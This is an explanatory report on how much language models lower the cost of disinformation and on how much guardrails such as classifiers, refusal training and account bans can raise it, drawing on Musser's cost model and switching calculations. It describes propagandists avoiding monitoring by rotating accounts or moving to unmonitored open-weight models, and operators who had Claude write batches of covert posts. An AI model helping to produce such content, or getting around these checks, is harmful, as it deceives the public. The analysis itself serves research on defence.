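# Disinformation Uplift and the Effect of AI Guardrails on the Cost of Misleading Content

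## What disinformation uplift means and where guardrails act

Large language models are AI systems that write text in answer to a written request, or prompt. They can draft a news article or a batch of social media posts in seconds, so propagandists can use them to produce misleading content with far less labour. Disinformation uplift is how much more an actor achieves, or how much less it pays, with a model than without one. The companies that run the models try to prevent propagandists from gaining this uplift by using guardrails, which are any measures that prevent or detect misuse.

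Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads to deceive. Usage varies, and *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an early survey, uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods without an explicit intent to mislead.

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to shift opinion or political outcomes, often with fake accounts or outlets. It need not contain any false statements. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) define it by its covert or deceptive method, whether or not the message is true. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a Kenyan case in its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The operator ordered posts in batches of fifty,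 many praising a minister for stopping an electricity price rise. Each post could have been accurate. The deception lay in presenting them as the spontaneous views of ordinary Kenyans, which a filter that looks for false claims would not detect.

Chatbots also spread falsehoods when nobody asks them to. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to test six popular chatbots on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. They asked each chatbot two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed the falsehood was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected a narrative that blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic monastery.

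That tests whether a chatbot gives accurate answers to a user who wants the truth. A chatbot that correctly blames Russia when asked about the monastery may still write an article blaming Ukraine when a propagandist tells it to. Tests of such requests measure a compliance rate, the share of requests for false content that the model fulfils. Uplift concerns only false content produced on request.

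### Uplift depends on the baseline

In its chapter on hacking, Anthropic describes uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an actor's work. Applied to propaganda, speed would be how soon a slanted story follows an event, scale how many posts, languages or personas one person can keep going, and depth how much specialist or local knowledge the material shows. For influence operations, Anthropic instead uses the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far content has travelled. Reach does not necessarily indicate uplift, because an operation that reaches nobody may still have saved its owner the wages of ten writers, and a state broadcaster may reach millions with material that its staff could have written without AI.

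Uplift is measured against a baseline, and "without AI" can mean several things. Some invented figures illustrate how much the choice of baseline affects the result. Suppose a propagandist needs ten minutes to write a post by hand and half a minute to copy one from elsewhere. With a commercial model on the provider's servers, the propagandist can produce a usable post in two minutes, including checking. With a somewhat weaker open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, it takes three.

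| What the commercial model replaces | Time per post without it | Time saved per post |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Copying existing text | 0.5 minutes | −1.5 minutes |
| An open-weight model | 3 minutes | 1 minute |

If guardrails double the time needed with the commercial model from two minutes to four, that model still saves six minutes over writing by hand. But the propagandist would do better to switch to the open-weight model, which takes three minutes, so the guardrails reduce the time saved from eight minutes to seven. Stricter guardrails cannot reduce it further while the open-weight model is available.

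Writing by hand is the usual baseline in the literature, and it has drawbacks besides the cost of wages. Operators can hire freelancers in the target country, who know the culture, but *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmarking study, points out that freelancers can more easily compromise the operation's security. Goldstein and colleagues describe how people linked to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organisation behind much of the online interference in the 2016 US election, hired unwitting journalists for front outlets. The journalists exposed the outlets after looking into who was publishing them.

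Copying looks almost free in the table because the table counts only labour. But platforms often caught networks of automated accounts by their identical wording. The Inside Syria Media Center, a Russian military intelligence front, was exposed after its invented journalists plagiarised one another and an editor at a publication that had received a submission began to ask questions. A language model words each text differently, so its advantage over copying is a lower risk of discovery, which isn't measured by minutes or dollars per post. Copying is also a realistic baseline, because several operators in the Anthropic cases had Claude rewrite real news articles that they would otherwise have copied.

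The open-weight baseline matters most for judging guardrails. In its summary of the 2023 study, OpenAI expected propagandists to turn to open-source models if companies kept the best models private or under control. Researchers can also test a safeguards-off model, a version without its refusal training or filters. Comparing it with a human writer gives the raw uplift, and comparing it with the normal version shows how much of that uplift the guardrails remove.

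### Where a model helps in an operation

An operation starts with the choice of a narrative, and AI helps with this step unevenly. For the report *Truth Lies and Automation*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on six propaganda tasks. It easily mimicked the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, though the researchers could not tell how potential followers would respond. Many of the operators that Anthropic caught had settled their talking points before they used Claude. Others had Claude draft doctrine manuals and lists of targets.

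The saving is clearest in writing. In the CSET tests, GPT-3 excelled at producing short variations on a theme with little human involvement. It did well at expanding a headline into a story and, in a small trial, reasonably well at rewriting a news article from a new slant. For messages aimed at a particular group or meant to change minds, the researchers paired the model with a person who wrote the prompts and picked the best outputs. They called these results a low-end estimate of what such systems could offer, and the model is now six years old. Translation also belongs to this stage. One commercial network in the Anthropic report published in about 20 languages.

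Next, the operator needs accounts to post from. A model can invent names and biographies and write software that makes an account look established before its first political post. The operator still has to register the accounts and keep the platform from removing them.

Language models help disinformation campaigns least with distribution. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* divides effective disinformation into convincing content and a network that propagates it, and a text generator supplies only the content. Code from the model can schedule uploads, but it does not bring an audience. Anthropic found that most of the material it traced drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest reach came where state radio and television carried it. In 2021, CSET's researchers had already advised defenders to target fake accounts and similar infrastructure rather than try to work out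 who or what wrote a text.

Operators finally measure how their messages perform and use the results to revise them. They often try a message on one platform before they spread it to others. Ben Buchanan, who co-wrote the CSET study, told Axios in *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) that GPT-3's strength was scale, since an operator could try many variants and keep whatever worked. But it is hard to know what worked, because clicks and shares are poor proxies for a change of opinion, as Goldstein and colleagues note. An operator may therefore be tuning its messages faster but to the wrong signal.

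A model that makes writing free saves an operation at most what it would have spent on writing. If writing takes a fifth of the budget, an operation of the same size saves at most a fifth. Writing takes a larger share of the budget for a website that needs hundreds of articles than for a campaign whose main expense is airtime.

### What happens to one request

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot for a news story about a candidate's arrest that never happened. Guardrails can act at four points.

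1. **Input classifier.** A guard classifier is a separate model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe under a written list of hazards. At this point it reads the request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several classifiers running at once, each a version of Claude that watches for one type of harm. A hit does not always mean a block: Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer, and only in a narrow set of cases does it stop the answer altogether.
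2. **Trained refusal.** If the request gets through, the main model may decline it, out of a habit that it learned in training. It may also comply in part, for instance by writing the story but labelling it as fiction.
3. **Output classifier.** A guard classifier reads the finished answer before or as it reaches the user. It now has a whole article to judge and not just a one-line request, but the text alone does not reveal whether the arrest happened.
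4. **Account monitoring.** The provider looks for abusive patterns across a user's requests and can ban the account. The chance per output that it detects the misuse and penalises the account is the detection rate, which cost models write as λ.

These safeguards form three layers: an input classifier, the main model and an output classifier. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this approach defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2026) reproduces the usual picture of it, slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up, so that one layer stops what another misses. Some disinformation can still get through all three layers, because each faces the same ambiguity about a request's purpose. *Ethical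 and social risks of harm from Language Models* gives the example of a request for an email in the voice of a famous journalist, which could be used in a comedy sketch or a scam.

A classifier's recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags. A provider can usually raise recall by lowering the threshold for a flag, but this also blocks more legitimate requests from novelists, satirists and teachers of media literacy. Over-refusal means declining or blocking legitimate requests, whether the classifier or the main model does it.

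Account monitoring avoids part of the ambiguity because it covers many requests together. Fifty cheerful posts about an electricity tariff look suspicious as a batch, even though each one looks harmless. Anthropic adds that an AI provider may see an operation while its owners are still building it, whereas a social media company usually sees it only once the content is circulating. However, the provider can't see what happens to the text after it leaves the service, and a ban does little to hinder someone with spare accounts. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

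Guardrails can act at all four points only on a service that the provider runs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its trained refusal but not the maker's classifiers or account monitoring.

### Where the cost question came from

The argument over cost began with GPT-3. In October 2020 researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss the model, and Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarised the discussion in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. One participant doubted that the danger was large, since photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears. According to the summary, human labour might also still be more cost-effective than automation. Others thought automated text would be much cheaper than training and paying people. Everyone agreed that the economics needed study, and the open questions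 at the end of the summary include how the cost and skill required for misuse compare with those of other ways to reach the same goal.

In May 2021 CSET's researchers concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the humans in an operation but would let them work at a much greater scale. They imagined managers instructing a machine and selecting from its output instead of overseeing teams of writers. That December, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* listed "making disinformation cheaper and more effective" among the malicious uses of language models. It cited the doubt from the 2020 meeting but, like CSET's researchers, described a division of labour in which the model generates hundreds of samples and a person chooses among them. It classed the risk as anticipated rather than observed, and did not settle whether propagandists had any incentive to prefer language models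 to simpler methods.

Goldstein and colleagues published their study in January 2023 as a collaboration between OpenAI, Georgetown's CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory. They grouped the likely changes under three headings that the disinformation researcher Camille François had introduced: actors, behaviour and content. Cheaper text could bring in new actors and give an advantage to firms that sell propaganda as a service. They expected behaviour to change through larger campaigns and new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with one target at a time. Content could become more convincing where propagandists know the target's language or culture poorly, and harder to discover because the wording no longer repeats.

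They also put the old disagreement into a formula. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L*ₕ the number of posts a person can write in an hour and *L*ᵣ the number of machine-written posts a person can review in an hour. Let *p* be the usable-output rate, the share of the model's outputs that an operator can post after at most a light edit. Writing one post by hand costs *w*/*L*ₕ. With a model, the operator must review 1/*p* drafts on average to find a usable one, which costs *w*/(*p* × *L*ᵣ) if running the model costs next to nothing. The model is cheaper whenever

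*L*ᵣ/*L*ₕ > 1/*p*.

If one draft in five is usable, a model saves money only if a person can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Goldstein and colleagues considered that a very moderate assumption, and it seems reasonable for short posts. The wage cancels out of the comparison, so low pay alone does not make human writers cheaper. The doubt from 2020 still applies only where the model itself is expensive, as when an actor trains one from scratch for a single short campaign.

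The formula covers writing and reviewing, and its only baseline is a human writer. It has no term for a refused request or a banned account. Micah Musser, a co-author, expanded the calculation into a cost model that includes such a term.

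## The cost of writing disinformation by hand and with a language model

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates what a propagandist pays for one short social media post of about 40 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to bill for text. It compares a post that a person writes with one that a model drafts and a person checks. The first half of the paper assumes that nothing stops the propagandist from using the model.

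### What a hand-written post costs

A hand-written post again costs the hourly wage divided by the number of posts written in an hour, here *w*/*L*. Influence operations keep their payrolls secret, so Musser estimated both numbers from press reports on Russian troll farms, offices where paid staff post under false identities. The reports covered the IRA and Cyber Front Z, which appears to be linked to the IRA. The last column below divides pay by output where reporters found both.

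| Source of the estimate | Pay per hour | Posts per hour | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRA job advertisements, 2014–15 | $2.86–9.53 | not reported | – |
| IRA budget and quotas, 2014 | $3.62–5.44 | 5–6.25 tweets | $0.58–1.09 |
| Cyber Front Z job offer, 2022 | $1.41–2.78 | 20–25 comments | $0.06–0.14 |

The advertisements offered 40,000 rubles a month. The range in dollars is wide because the ruble collapsed in late 2014 and a month's work might have meant 160 hours or 240. The budget figures are based on the assumption that the IRA's 600 employees shared the half of its $10 million budget set aside for cash payments. A reporter who got through a job interview at Cyber Front Z learned that the quota was 200 comments a shift.

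Musser treated every wage from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and every output from 5 to 25 posts an hour as equally likely. The cheapest post then costs $0.06, the most expensive $1.91 and the average $0.44. The average is close to the 50 cents a post that Chinese government commenters supposedly earned, but it fits neither Russian operation well. Cyber Front Z combined low pay with high quotas, a link that is lost when wage and output are drawn independently. Its comments cost 6 to 14 cents each, so a model could save it far less per post than it would save an operation with average costs.

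The quotas cover everything the staff posted, including copied text, so Musser interprets *w*/*L* as the average cost per post over a whole campaign, not the cost of writing each post from scratch.

### Adding a model and a reviewer

When a model writes the drafts, a usable post costs

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*)/*p*.

The speedup factor *α* is how many times faster a person can prompt for and review a draft than write a post. A reviewer gets through *αL* drafts an hour, which Goldstein and colleagues called *L*ᵣ. The inference cost *IC* is the price of running the model for one draft, so the sum in brackets is the cost of one reviewed draft. As before, dividing by *p* accounts for the cost of rejected drafts.

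Both *α* and *p* depend on how the reviewer works. A reviewer who rewords prompts and repairs weak drafts will get usable posts from more of the drafts, but review fewer per hour, than one who only accepts or rejects them. Musser therefore calculated results for every value of *p*.

Nobody had measured *α* for propagandists, so the estimate comes from studies of programmers using tools that suggest code. At Google, programmers accepted a quarter of such a tool's suggestions and became 6% more efficient, which implies an *α* of about 4.3. Other coding studies pointed to values from just over 2 to about 10, and Musser used 2 to 10. The estimate is shaky because checking whether code works differs from checking whether a tweet sounds right.

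For *IC*, Musser started from the 2023 prices of OpenAI and its competitor Cohere, which were $0.0006 to $0.0024 for a 40-token post. Musser set the upper limit ten times higher, at $0.024, to allow for operators who run a model on their own hardware. Averaged over all these ranges, reviewing a draft costs about 9 cents and generating it about 1 cent. Reviewing costs more because even a quick look at a draft takes paid time, while generating 40 tokens takes very little computing.

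Musser then drew 10,000 random sets of values from the ranges. On average, the model became cheaper than a human writer once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. Setting the two costs equal shows where this figure comes from:

break-even *p* = 1/*α* + *IC* × *L*/*w*.

The average of 1/*α*, where *α* is the speedup, is about 0.20, and computing adds roughly 0.04. The wage affects only the small computing term, so it matters much less than the speedup, whose range from 2 to 10 accounts for most of the spread between 12% and 51%.

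The share of model outputs that are usable probably passed 25% years ago, at least for undemanding work. Musser cites an experiment in which researchers had GPT-3 write 18 propaganda articles and judged only two of them irrelevant to the intended claim. Relevance is a low standard for usability, but propagandists may not need a higher one.

Musser expected a model that produces usable text 75% of the time to cut the cost per post by about 67%. That would save about $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts, with a 95% interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimated from the file sizes of Twitter's published data that networks tied to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each exceeded ten million tweets by the end of 2021. However, many of the Saudi tweets were automated quotations from the Quran, which no one had to write, so a language model might have made such a campaign more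 convincing but not much cheaper.

### One post at 2023 and 2026 prices

Suppose a propagandist pays $4 an hour to writers who produce ten posts an hour, so each post costs $0.40. Suppose also that a language model generates drafts for $0.001 each, half of them are usable, and reviewing a draft is five times as fast as writing a post.

- Reviewing one draft costs $4/(5 × 10) = $0.08.
- Generating it brings the total to $0.081.
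- Each usable post takes two drafts and costs $0.081/0.5 = $0.162.

The saving is about 60%. The model breaks even at a *p* of about 0.20, where $0.081/*p* equals $0.40. Computing accounts for $0.002 of the $0.162.

In 2023, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, then its best model. In autumn 2026, it listed GPT-6 Astra at $50 and the small GPT-6 Luna at $0.50. Google charged $3.75 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and also offered a free tier. The next table repeats the example at these prices, assuming a 200-token prompt for each 40-token post. The last column assumes no reviewer, so the formula reduces to *IC*/*p*.

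| Model | One draft | Usable post, with reviewer | Usable post, no reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 example | $0.001 | $0.162 | $0.002 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.00004 | $0.160 | $0.00008 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.0003 | $0.161 | $0.0006 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.004 | $0.168 | $0.008 |

Token prices hardly matter as long as a person checks every draft. OpenAI cut the price of the cheapest version of GPT-5.6 by about 80% in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). In the example, that cut saves less than a tenth of a cent per reviewed post. Computing becomes a serious expense only if a costly model reasons at length before it writes. Google bills such "thinking" as output. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, a thousand tokens of it would cost 5 cents a draft, compared with 8 cents for the reviewer.

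Removing the reviewer lowers the cost far more than any cut in the model's price. Ten million usable posts cost $4 million by hand, about $1.6 million with a reviewer and $800 with GPT-6 Luna alone, but without a reviewer the operator also posts the unusable half of the model's output. In 2023 Musser thought most operators would not accept this, except in campaigns that aim only to distract, where the quality of a single post hardly matters. An operator who spent $4.6 million training a custom model, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost, and posted its output unreviewed would recover the money after about 10.7 million posts that people would otherwise have written.

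Of the 2023 assumptions, the need for a human reviewer is the most outdated. Models now follow instructions better, and an operator can use a second model to screen the drafts for another fraction of a cent. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Having a person approve every reply would have slowed such a network considerably.

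The range for *α* also looks too low for short posts. In the example, a reviewer has 72 seconds for each draft, including the time to write the prompt. The Kenyan operator that Anthropic caught ordered posts in batches of fifty, and someone skimming a batch might need ten seconds per post. At that speed, a usable post costs about 2 cents instead of 16.

The wage figures are also old, and newer ones are scarce. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the BBC's *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe* followed a recruit whose organiser promised 3,000 lei ($170) a month for TikTok and Facebook posts. If that was a full-time job, it paid roughly $0.70 to $1.10 an hour, less than Musser's lowest estimate. The network trained recruits to write with ChatGPT but warned them against using too much AI, because posts should feel "organic". Operators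 may therefore keep paying people to make text look less machine-written, even when they have a language model that costs almost nothing to use.

### Whether writing was ever the expensive part

Musser acknowledges that maintaining fake accounts often costs more than producing content, but leaves accounts out of the model because an established operation has already paid for them. If an operation spends a fifth of its budget on writing, cutting that expense by 67% saves about 13% of the total budget.

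Some critics doubt that the saving matters. When someone leaked LLaMA, a language model Meta had meant only for researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that disinformation was already very cheap to produce and that cost was not what held propagandists back. They pointed out that slightly weaker models had been public for years without a documented case of malicious use outside research. They also compared propaganda with spam, where the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for it. They later withdrew their support for one part of that comparison, a theory that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, after a researcher with field experience in Nigeria disputed it.

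Documented attempts to use AI for disinformation were once missing, but AI companies now publish reports full of them. The main argument never depended on their absence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written after the 2024 elections, repeats the argument that generative AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but not to distribute.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that more supply leads to more consumption only if people want misinformation that they cannot find, and that it is already plentiful, free and mostly ignored. A small group of very active, often strongly partisan users consumes most of it. Everyone else relies on a handful of mainstream outlets and would seldom see the new material, however good it was. Their evidence comes mainly from wealthy democracies, and they concede that more supply could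 have a larger effect elsewhere.

Simon and Altay returned to the question after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025). They note that advertisers spent $1.35 billion on online campaign ads with Google and Meta during the US presidential race, although careful studies find that political ads change few votes. A $3 million saving on text looks small next to that sum, but the comparison isn't quite fair because a covert operation may have aims that don't require winning over an electorate, such as harassing a journalist or making a fringe view look popular.

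*Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 study of how influencers, political consultants and others use deepfakes, identifies social context, rather than quality, cost or distribution, as a main constraint on whether content resonates or reaches anyone. It also finds that many creators make their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational damage. These creators are often public figures with their own audiences, so the finding may not apply to anonymous accounts that post text.

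### What fake accounts cost

"Distribution" covers both accounts and attention, and accounts have a market price. The Cambridge researchers tracked vendors who sell the text-message codes that platforms require for new accounts. From July 2024 to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.08 on Facebook, $0.10 on X and Instagram, and $0.11 on TikTok, but $0.89 on Telegram and $1.02 on WhatsApp. The Jerusalem Post reported that Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial".

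At these prices, a thousand accounts on X cost about $100. If each account publishes ten posts, writing them by hand at the example's 40 cents each costs $4,000, far more than the accounts. With unreviewed text from GPT-6 Luna, the same ten thousand posts cost 80 cents, and the accounts make up almost the entire cost. Musser's caveat about accounts therefore holds better for automated operations than for the troll farms behind the wage figures, at least for registration costs.

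A verification code provides at most an empty account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. An operator must then keep the account from being removed and attract followers. Fake engagement is also for sale. A 2022 study that the university cites found that about €10 bought 200 comments or 90,000 views. At about 5 cents, a comment already posted costs less than a third as much as a reviewed post in the example. None of these purchases provides real readers, so attention remains the stronger part of the distribution argument.

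### How cheap text can help with distribution

Cheaper writing can make distribution easier, although the critics treat the two as separate expenses. Goldstein and colleagues describe how Twitter changed how it ranked trending topics to reduce the influence of bots. Some well-resourced state operations then moved from large automated networks to fewer, more carefully developed personas. A model lets an operator run many such personas at once, since varied text may be harder for platforms to detect than copied text, as Musser notes in a summary for CSET. If accounts last longer as a result, the operator needs fewer replacements, a saving that the cost formula does not count.

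Officials read letters from the public as part of their job, so a campaign that floods them with letters or consultation responses doesn't have to find an audience, and much of its work is producing enough different texts. Goldstein and colleagues cite a field experiment in which researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. The legislators answered the GPT-3 emails only slightly less often on some topics and just as often on others. In another case, a medical student submitted machine-written comments to Idaho's consultation on its Medicaid health programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people.

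Cheap text also makes it practical to write for small audiences. Rewriting one post for fifty different groups costs $20 by hand in the example and about $8 with a model and a reviewer. Goldstein and colleagues imagine a website that shows readers a different article for each combination of their characteristics, which human writers could not feasibly produce. Models bring a similar saving in translation, which matters most to operators whose foreign-language posts used to contain mistakes that gave them away.

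Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that this tailoring achieves much. They argue that a model does not improve the systems that deliver a message to a chosen person. In 2023, the evidence showed that personalised political messages had small effects that depended on context. Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried, and thought that the biggest threat from language models was probably personalised conversation rather than cheaper messages. A conversation requires a new reply every few moments, so a paid writer working by hand can handle only a few targets at once. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, a 40-token reply to a 2,000-token conversation costs about a fiftieth of a cent.

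## What a guardrail adds to the cost

The second half of Musser's paper adds account monitoring to the cost formula. A banned propagandist can open another account and continue the campaign, but loses working time to the interruption. Musser calculates how often a provider must catch the propagandist before the interruptions cancel the saving.

### The cost of getting caught

The added cost depends on the detection rate per output, *λ*, and the penalty, *P*, which is the cost to the propagandist of each detection. Musser set *P* at half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, to cover opening a new account and getting back to work, and said this range may be generous. At the wages used in the paper, *P* averages $6.84.

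Musser assumes that *λ* is the same for every output and that each new account starts with a clean record. Every draft then carries an expected penalty of *Pλ*, on top of the cost of reviewing it, *w*/(*αL*), and of generating it, *IC*. Rejected drafts can give the propagandist away just as good ones can, so the penalty also counts once for every draft and not once for every post. With a usable-output rate of *p*, a usable post costs

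(1/*p*)(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC* + *Pλ*).

The earlier propagandist pays $4 an hour for ten hand-written posts, or 40 cents each, while a reviewed draft costs 8.1 cents. Suppose 90% of drafts are now usable, up from half, and replacing a banned account takes an hour, so *P* is $4. Without monitoring, a usable post costs 9 cents.

| Detection rate | Average outputs before a ban | Cost per usable post | Added cost over ten million posts |
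|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $0.090 | $4,400 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $0.094 | $44,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $0.134 | $440,000 |
| 7% | 14 | $0.40 | $3.1 million |

In the last row, an account lasts for about 14 drafts, which yield 13 usable posts. Reviewing them takes 17 minutes and replacing the account takes an hour, so the worker produces about ten posts an hour, the same as when writing by hand. The model then saves nothing, so $3.1 million is the most that monitoring can add.

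Musser repeated the calculation with 10,000 sets of values. Below a detection rate of about 0.1%, monitoring made little difference to the propagandist's costs. Between 0.1% and 1%, the added cost grew by similar dollar amounts for good and bad models. Somewhere between 1% and 10%, it cancelled the whole saving from using the model. For a model with a *p* of 75%, this happened at 4% on average, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 12%. A better model saves more, so a provider needs a higher detection rate to cancel the saving.

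Musser does not estimate *λ* for any real service. The summary for CSET describes a rate of 10% as extremely hard to achieve in practice.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the detection rate, because the formula contains only their product. If the propagandist can replace an account in six minutes, *P* falls to 40 cents and the provider would have to catch 70% of outputs to cancel the saving. An operator with a stock of spare accounts may face a penalty close to that. If each new account also requires a $20 subscription, *P* rises to $24 and a detection rate of 1.2% is enough.

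A constant *λ* is a simplification, because monitoring relies on patterns across many requests. The first few posts from a new account are probably less likely to get it caught than the five-hundredth. But a provider that has studied an operation can look for the same habits in new accounts, so a replacement account may be easier to detect from the start.

### When the propagandist can switch models

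So far the propagandist's only alternative has been to write by hand. An unmonitored open-weight model offers another. Let *p*₁ be the usable-output rate of the monitored model and *p*₂ that of the open one. If both cost the same to run, the monitored model is cheaper as long as

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC* + *Pλ*)/*p*₁ < (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*)/*p*₂.

Multiplying both sides by *p*₁ and subtracting the cost of a reviewed draft gives the switching condition. The propagandist stays with the monitored model only while

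*Pλ* < (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*p*₂.

The last factor is the proportion by which the monitored model outperforms the open one. If the open model is at least as good, the right-hand side is zero or negative and monitoring has no effect on the propagandist's costs, because the propagandist would not use the monitored model anyway.

Suppose the open model in the example is 90% as good as the monitored one, so *p*₂ is 0.81. A usable post then costs 10 cents with the open model and 9 cents with the monitored one. The propagandist switches to the open model once the expected penalties exceed that one-cent difference, which happens at a detection rate of about 0.2%, or one ban for every 440 outputs. Over ten million posts, guardrails can add at most $100,000, compared with $3.1 million when the only alternative was writing posts by hand. Better detection and harsher penalties can't raise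 this limit, because a propagandist who has switched no longer pays the penalties.

Musser's own estimate is similar. If both models produce usable text more than half the time and the open model is 90% as good, the best possible monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts. This agrees with the switching condition. Elsewhere the paper gives a limit of $740,000 for two models that are usable 75% and 70% of the time, with an interval that reaches $3 million. Those two figures don't follow from the switching condition, which gives just under $100,000 at Musser's average values and about $930,000 at the most expensive ones.

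These limits leave out the cost of setting up an open-weight model. Musser considers a propagandist who spends $600 on fine-tuning, or further training, to make a downloaded model as good as a monitored one. With a detection rate of 0.1%, the investment pays off after about 130,000 outputs (95% interval: 38,000 to 420,000). Training a large model from scratch for $4.6 million would save money over the fine-tuned one only after about 410 million outputs, so propagandists depend on models that others release.

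Setup costs make guardrails more effective against small campaigns. In the example, 5,000 posts cost $2,000 by hand and $450 with the model if nobody monitors it. With the open model, they cost $500 plus $600 for setup. Guardrails can therefore add as much as $650, which more than doubles the cost. For a campaign of ten million posts, the $600 hardly matters. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company avoids most of the setup cost, but the host can then monitor its customers.

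### How good open-weight models are now

In 2023 Musser thought that private companies still held most of the best models, and expected propagandists to try services like ChatGPT first. Closed models' lead over open-weight models has since shrunk to about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the two on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

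Other measurements point to a similar lag. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or eight points on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of five points on 1 September and noted that the gap resets with every release cycle. A propagandist's best choice may therefore change several times a year.

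These scores don't measure the share of outputs that are usable, so although Kimi's score is 92% of Claude's, *p*₂ need not be 92% of *p*₁. The lag in months is easier to interpret. A propagandist who switches to Kimi gives up about three months of progress, which probably matters very little for a 40-token post. Mozilla finds the difference between open and closed models mainly in tasks that take eight hours or more, while a post in the example takes six minutes to write by hand.

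Tests on political text also suggest that *p*₂ is close to *p*₁. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked British participants whether a person or an AI had written election posts and articles. The open-weight Llama 3 passed as human more often than any of the other 12 models, and several small open models did about as well as GPT-4. Passing as human is closer to what a propagandist needs than a high score in mathematics, though text that passes may still be unusable.

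*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that small open-weight models on ordinary hardware could keep up a consistent political voice across many topics. On five of six measures, texts from four models showed no statistically significant differences. Most of the comparisons used only 32 observations, so they could easily have missed moderate differences.

The table shows how much the added cost in the example depends on the quality of the open model.

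| Open model's *p*₂ as a share of *p*₁ | Detection rate at which the propagandist switches | Most that guardrails can add over ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| No open model | 7% | $3.1 million |
| 50% | 2% | $900,000 |
| 80% | 0.5% | $225,000 |
| 90% | 0.2% | $100,000 |
| 95% | 0.1% | $47,000 |
| 99% | 0.02% | $9,000 |

For short posts, the last two rows are probably the most realistic today. Monitoring may still add more to the cost of harder work, such as running a network of personas that hold long conversations, because open-weight models' lag behind the frontier varies by task. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to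 seven months.

The best open-weight models also need a lot of hardware. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. Someone with a single consumer graphics card has to use a smaller model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on one such card matched the frontier's performance within a year. An individual therefore gives up more quality by switching than a state agency does, though a model a year behind the frontier can still write a tweet.

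The most that guardrails can add to the cost falls much further if nobody reviews the drafts, to about $1,200 over ten million posts. At a computing cost of $0.001 per draft, each usable post costs $0.0011 with the monitored model and $0.0012 with the open one that is 90% as good. The propagandist would also publish more bad posts after switching to the open model, since 19% of its drafts are unusable, compared with 10% of the monitored model's.

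Without a reviewer, the two models may no longer cost the same to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one of its long hacking tests cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone running an automated campaign might choose an open model for its price alone.

### Adding refusals to the model

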